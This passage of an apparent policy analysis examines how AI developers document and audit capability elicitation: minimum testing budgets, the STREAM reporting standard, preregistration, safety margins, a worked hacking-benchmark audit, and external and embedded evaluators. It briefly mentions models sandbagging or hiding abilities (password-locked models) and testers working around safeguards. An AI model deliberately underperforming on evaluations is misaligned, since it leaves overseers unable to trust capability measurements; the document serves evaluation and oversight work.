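| Independent comparison | An outside team's score on the same tasks, with a promise to use the higher of the two |

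### Minimum budgets

Anthropic's first policy set a minimum of this kind by reserving 1% of compute for elicitation. A minimum prevents testers from stopping too early, but it doesn't prevent bad testing. A team could run a required ten attempts with the model's randomness set almost to zero, so that each attempt nearly repeats the last, and it could pad expert hours even more easily.

Fixed figures also go out of date. A minimum stated in money, such as an attacker's budget for each target, would stay useful longer than one stated in tokens, because the same sum buys more tokens as prices fall.

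Another objection is that requiring a high minimum effort for every model would waste money on models that are nowhere near dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum accepts lighter testing for models far from a threshold, because even a large measurement error wouldn't put them close to it. The minimum could likewise rise as a model's score approaches the threshold. The first, cheap test would still have to be good enough to show how far the model is from the threshold.

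Time may be harder to find than money. In April 2025 the Forum reported that assessing a model near a threshold typically took between a few days and a couple of weeks, or longer if early findings needed investigation. The EU Code's example of 20 business days is four weeks, so making it compulsory would have lengthened the typical assessment at the time.

### A record of what the testers tried

The most detailed proposal for a record is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies when developing it. Each criterion has a minimum level and a higher level that earns full credit.

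To meet the standard's minimum on elicitation, a developer must list how testers prompted the model, how they generated and chose its answers, and which tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning they used. For full credit, it must also give the token or time limits, the randomness settings, the fine-tuning data and the way it designed its prompts. It must separately explain which safeguards were active and how hard testers tried to get past them. In the standard's sample text, a fictional developer reports spending 240 hours on ways around its safeguards, plus 12 more on one test where the model often refused.

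STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not of the testing. A developer that spent ten minutes on prompts could get full credit for elicitation by describing them fully. The standard therefore works best alongside a minimum budget or a named attacker, so that readers have something to compare the record with.

Some details, such as a method for defeating safeguards or a set of training examples on pathogens, could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave these out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. The statement needs to be specific to be useful. "We read all 40 prompts and could not improve the score in a week" is much better evidence than "we reviewed the methods".

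Outsiders can apply the standard in practice. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used it to score reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published between April and June 2025. For most tests, two of the researchers scored each criterion independently, and then all three settled any disagreements. They also invited the companies to object. None of the reports described its elicitation in full, but each contained useful details that the others lacked.

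The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends that testers log every change they make to the set-up, their reason for it and its effect on the score, and that they also record the settings they discarded. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, guidance from the US standards institute NIST, which calls elicitation "performance optimisation".

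The guidance also recommends dividing the test tasks into three groups. Testers use two to five tasks to explore how the model behaves and 70–80% to tune their prompts and settings. They keep the remaining 20–30% unseen until the final run. Otherwise, they might fit their set-up to those particular tasks and overstate what the model can do on others.

The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* adds a baseline, a pilot study and the reporting of negative results. The institute wants its researchers to share failures mainly so that colleagues don't repeat them, but this would also help an auditor. A developer gives better evidence of a serious search by listing eight techniques that didn't raise the score than by listing only the one that did.

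These documents cover some kinds of test better than others. STREAM's first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, and the international guidance excludes tests of agents, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them. AISI found the steepest gains from larger token budgets in hacking tests, which often use agents.

### Plans written in advance

Testers who write their log after testing can leave out inconvenient runs. Preregistration, in which testers record their plan before they start, makes this harder. If the plan included a run at 50 million tokens and the report gives results only up to 10 million, a reader can ask why.

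The international guidance describes preregistration as best practice. The Frontier Model Forum agrees that preregistration stops testers from changing the scoring after they see the results, but warns that it may sometimes be undesirable, because testers often discover flaws in an experiment only once it is under way. To allow for this, developers could let testers change the plan if they date and explain each change.

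In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol that combines preregistration with reporting. Two of them work at the European Commission's AI Office, so the idea could eventually become influential in Europe, but it is not official policy. The AI Act lets companies rely on the Code of Practice only until a harmonised European standard is published. The Code leaves the format of effort records to each company, but such a standard could set a common one.

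### Showing whether gains have levelled off

STREAM asks developers to report results under important variations of the main test conditions, or to state that they didn't test any. In its sample table, an invented model scores 47.3% with the standard set-up, 52.6% with more scaffolding, and 63.7% when testers also raise the time and token limits and take the best of five answers. Readers can't tell whether the higher limits or the extra answers produced the last 11 points. Changing one thing at a time would be more useful.

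A score may also stop rising because the test has become too easy to measure further progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio later ran a harder version, in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached its ceiling. The same could happen when testers compare two budgets, so a developer that reports a plateau should also show that a better model could have scored higher.

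Some tests never reach a plateau. METR's 2024 guidelines also let testers stop once they had fixed the trivial failures and then dealt with the five most important remaining causes, even if new kinds of failure kept appearing. A reviewer could check this by reading the transcripts of the failed runs. METR presented the guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

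### A margin with an expiry date

*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 study of hidden abilities in password-locked models, notes that people have often found new capabilities in existing models, sometimes long after release. Developers can allow for this with a margin, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests they could also treat results as valid only for a limited time.

If a developer adds a margin to a model's test score and says how long it should hold, outsiders can test that prediction. Suppose a developer reports a score of 40%, adds 10 points and predicts that no one will get more than 50% from the model within six months. If someone gets 55% from the same model in month three, the margin was too small, and the developer has a reason to use a larger one next time. Outsiders can't test an undated promise to "account for uncertainty" in this way.

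METR's guidelines also called for evaluators to state on record that they knew of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that their safety margin was large enough. Ideally, a second team would later try to beat their score. Evaluators whose declarations kept turning out wrong would lose credibility, which gives them a reason to be careful.

### What an auditor could learn from one record

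Suppose a developer has 400 hacking tasks and keeps 100 of them for the final score. A model reaches the threshold if it solves 50 of the 100. The attacker in the developer's risk scenario is a criminal group that can spend $5,000 on each target. The testers use a helpful-only version of the model, allow one attempt per task and do no fine-tuning. They record four runs on the final tasks.

| Set-up | Token limit per attempt | Average cost per attempt | Staff hours so far | Tasks solved |
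|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, command line | 1 million | $0.25 | 10 | 18 |
| Custom scaffold | 1 million | $0.25 | 90 | 27 |
| Custom scaffold | 4 million | $1 | 92 | 33 |
| Custom scaffold | 16 million | $4 | 94 | 39 |

The developer adds a margin of 5 tasks to the best result, gets 44 and reports that the model is below the threshold.

If the auditor also had the full logs, they could confirm that the runs took place and that the model didn't fail because of refusals or crashes. They could also see that the score was still rising. With the custom scaffold, each fourfold increase in tokens added 6 tasks, or about 3 per doubling. If that continued, the model would use up the 5-task margin at about 51 million tokens and reach the threshold at about 200 million. An attempt would then cost about $51, so the criminal group could afford almost 100 attempts on each target.

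The record therefore doesn't support the developer's conclusion, and an auditor could see this without being an expert in elicitation. Further testing wouldn't cost much. Running all 100 tasks at 256 million tokens would cost about $6,400 if costs kept rising in proportion to the number of tokens.

But the auditor couldn't conclude that the model is above the threshold. The trend is based on three runs, and with one attempt per task, some of the gains could be luck. The score is also uncertain, because a result of 39 is consistent with a true success rate of about 30% to 49% if the 100 tasks are a fair sample of the attacks that worry the developer. The 5-task margin is too small to cover even that uncertainty, let alone any improvement in technique.

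The record is much less informative about the scaffold. Eighty hours of work on it added 9 tasks, more than any other step, but the testers recorded only one custom scaffold, so outsiders can't tell how many more tasks another 80 hours would have added, if any. The record also contains no evidence on what fine-tuning would do or whether the model was sandbagging.

An auditor also couldn't tell from the record alone whether it was complete. The four runs cost about $550 in total. If the developer's accounts showed that the team had spent $40,000 on the project, the auditor should ask about the rest. It might have gone to tuning on the other tasks, or to a fifth run that scored higher and was left out of the record.

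### Comparison with a second team

Suppose an outside team tests the same model on the same 100 tasks, also with 16 million tokens and one attempt per task, but builds its own scaffold. If the model solves 48 tasks, the developer's margin was too small. A result of 36 only weakly supports the developer, because the outside team may have had less time or skill.

The two lists of solved tasks would be more useful than the totals. If the outsiders solved 36 tasks and the developer's team also solved 30 of them, the two teams together solved 45 different tasks. That is one more than the developer's figure with its margin, even though the outsiders had the lower score. Some of the additional tasks would be solved only because the model had a second attempt, but an attacker could have a second attempt too.

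For a fair comparison, both teams need the same version of the model, with the same safeguards removed. They should work separately at first, since a second team that starts from the developer's scaffold is likely to miss the same things the developer missed. Afterwards they could combine their best ideas and run the test again.

### Who could do the checking

The independent evaluators that the EU Code requires are the obvious choice for the second team, since they could produce their own score before a release. The AI Office could then compare that score with the developer's record. Both checks are weaker if the developer decides what goes into the record.

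Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company, are better placed to notice missing test runs. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. If their access includes test logs and computing accounts, they could check whether a published record is complete.

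OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes a similar arrangement with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. An assessor whose scope covers only the monitoring of agents might never see a biology test. METR works inside both companies, so it could notice if one puts much more effort into testing than the other, though confidentiality may limit what it can publish.

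The companies gave these evaluators access voluntarily and may be able to end the arrangements. For a more dependable check, a regulator could make access to effort records a legal requirement and let embedded evaluators review them.

A third group of checkers should arrive under the White House accord of September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX. In December they agreed on these dates, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

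- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and they may not examine elicitation. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That describes containment, the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face. A company could therefore meet every deadline without its auditor reviewing any capability tests.

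The minimum standards due in January could still cover elicitation if the companies wanted them to. For instance, a company could require an effort record for every test it uses to conclude that a model is below a threshold, and ask its auditor to compare a sample of those records with the logs. This would be a normal audit task, and the auditor could do most of it without knowing how to build a scaffold.

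Some auditors want rules for their own work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both pieces come from people in the auditing business, who could profit from stricter requirements, but they are right that the accord's audits need common rules. A financial auditor can check a company's accounts against accounting standards. Without similar standards for elicitation, an AI auditor can check a developer's tests only against the developer's own promises, and two auditors could approve tests of very different strength.
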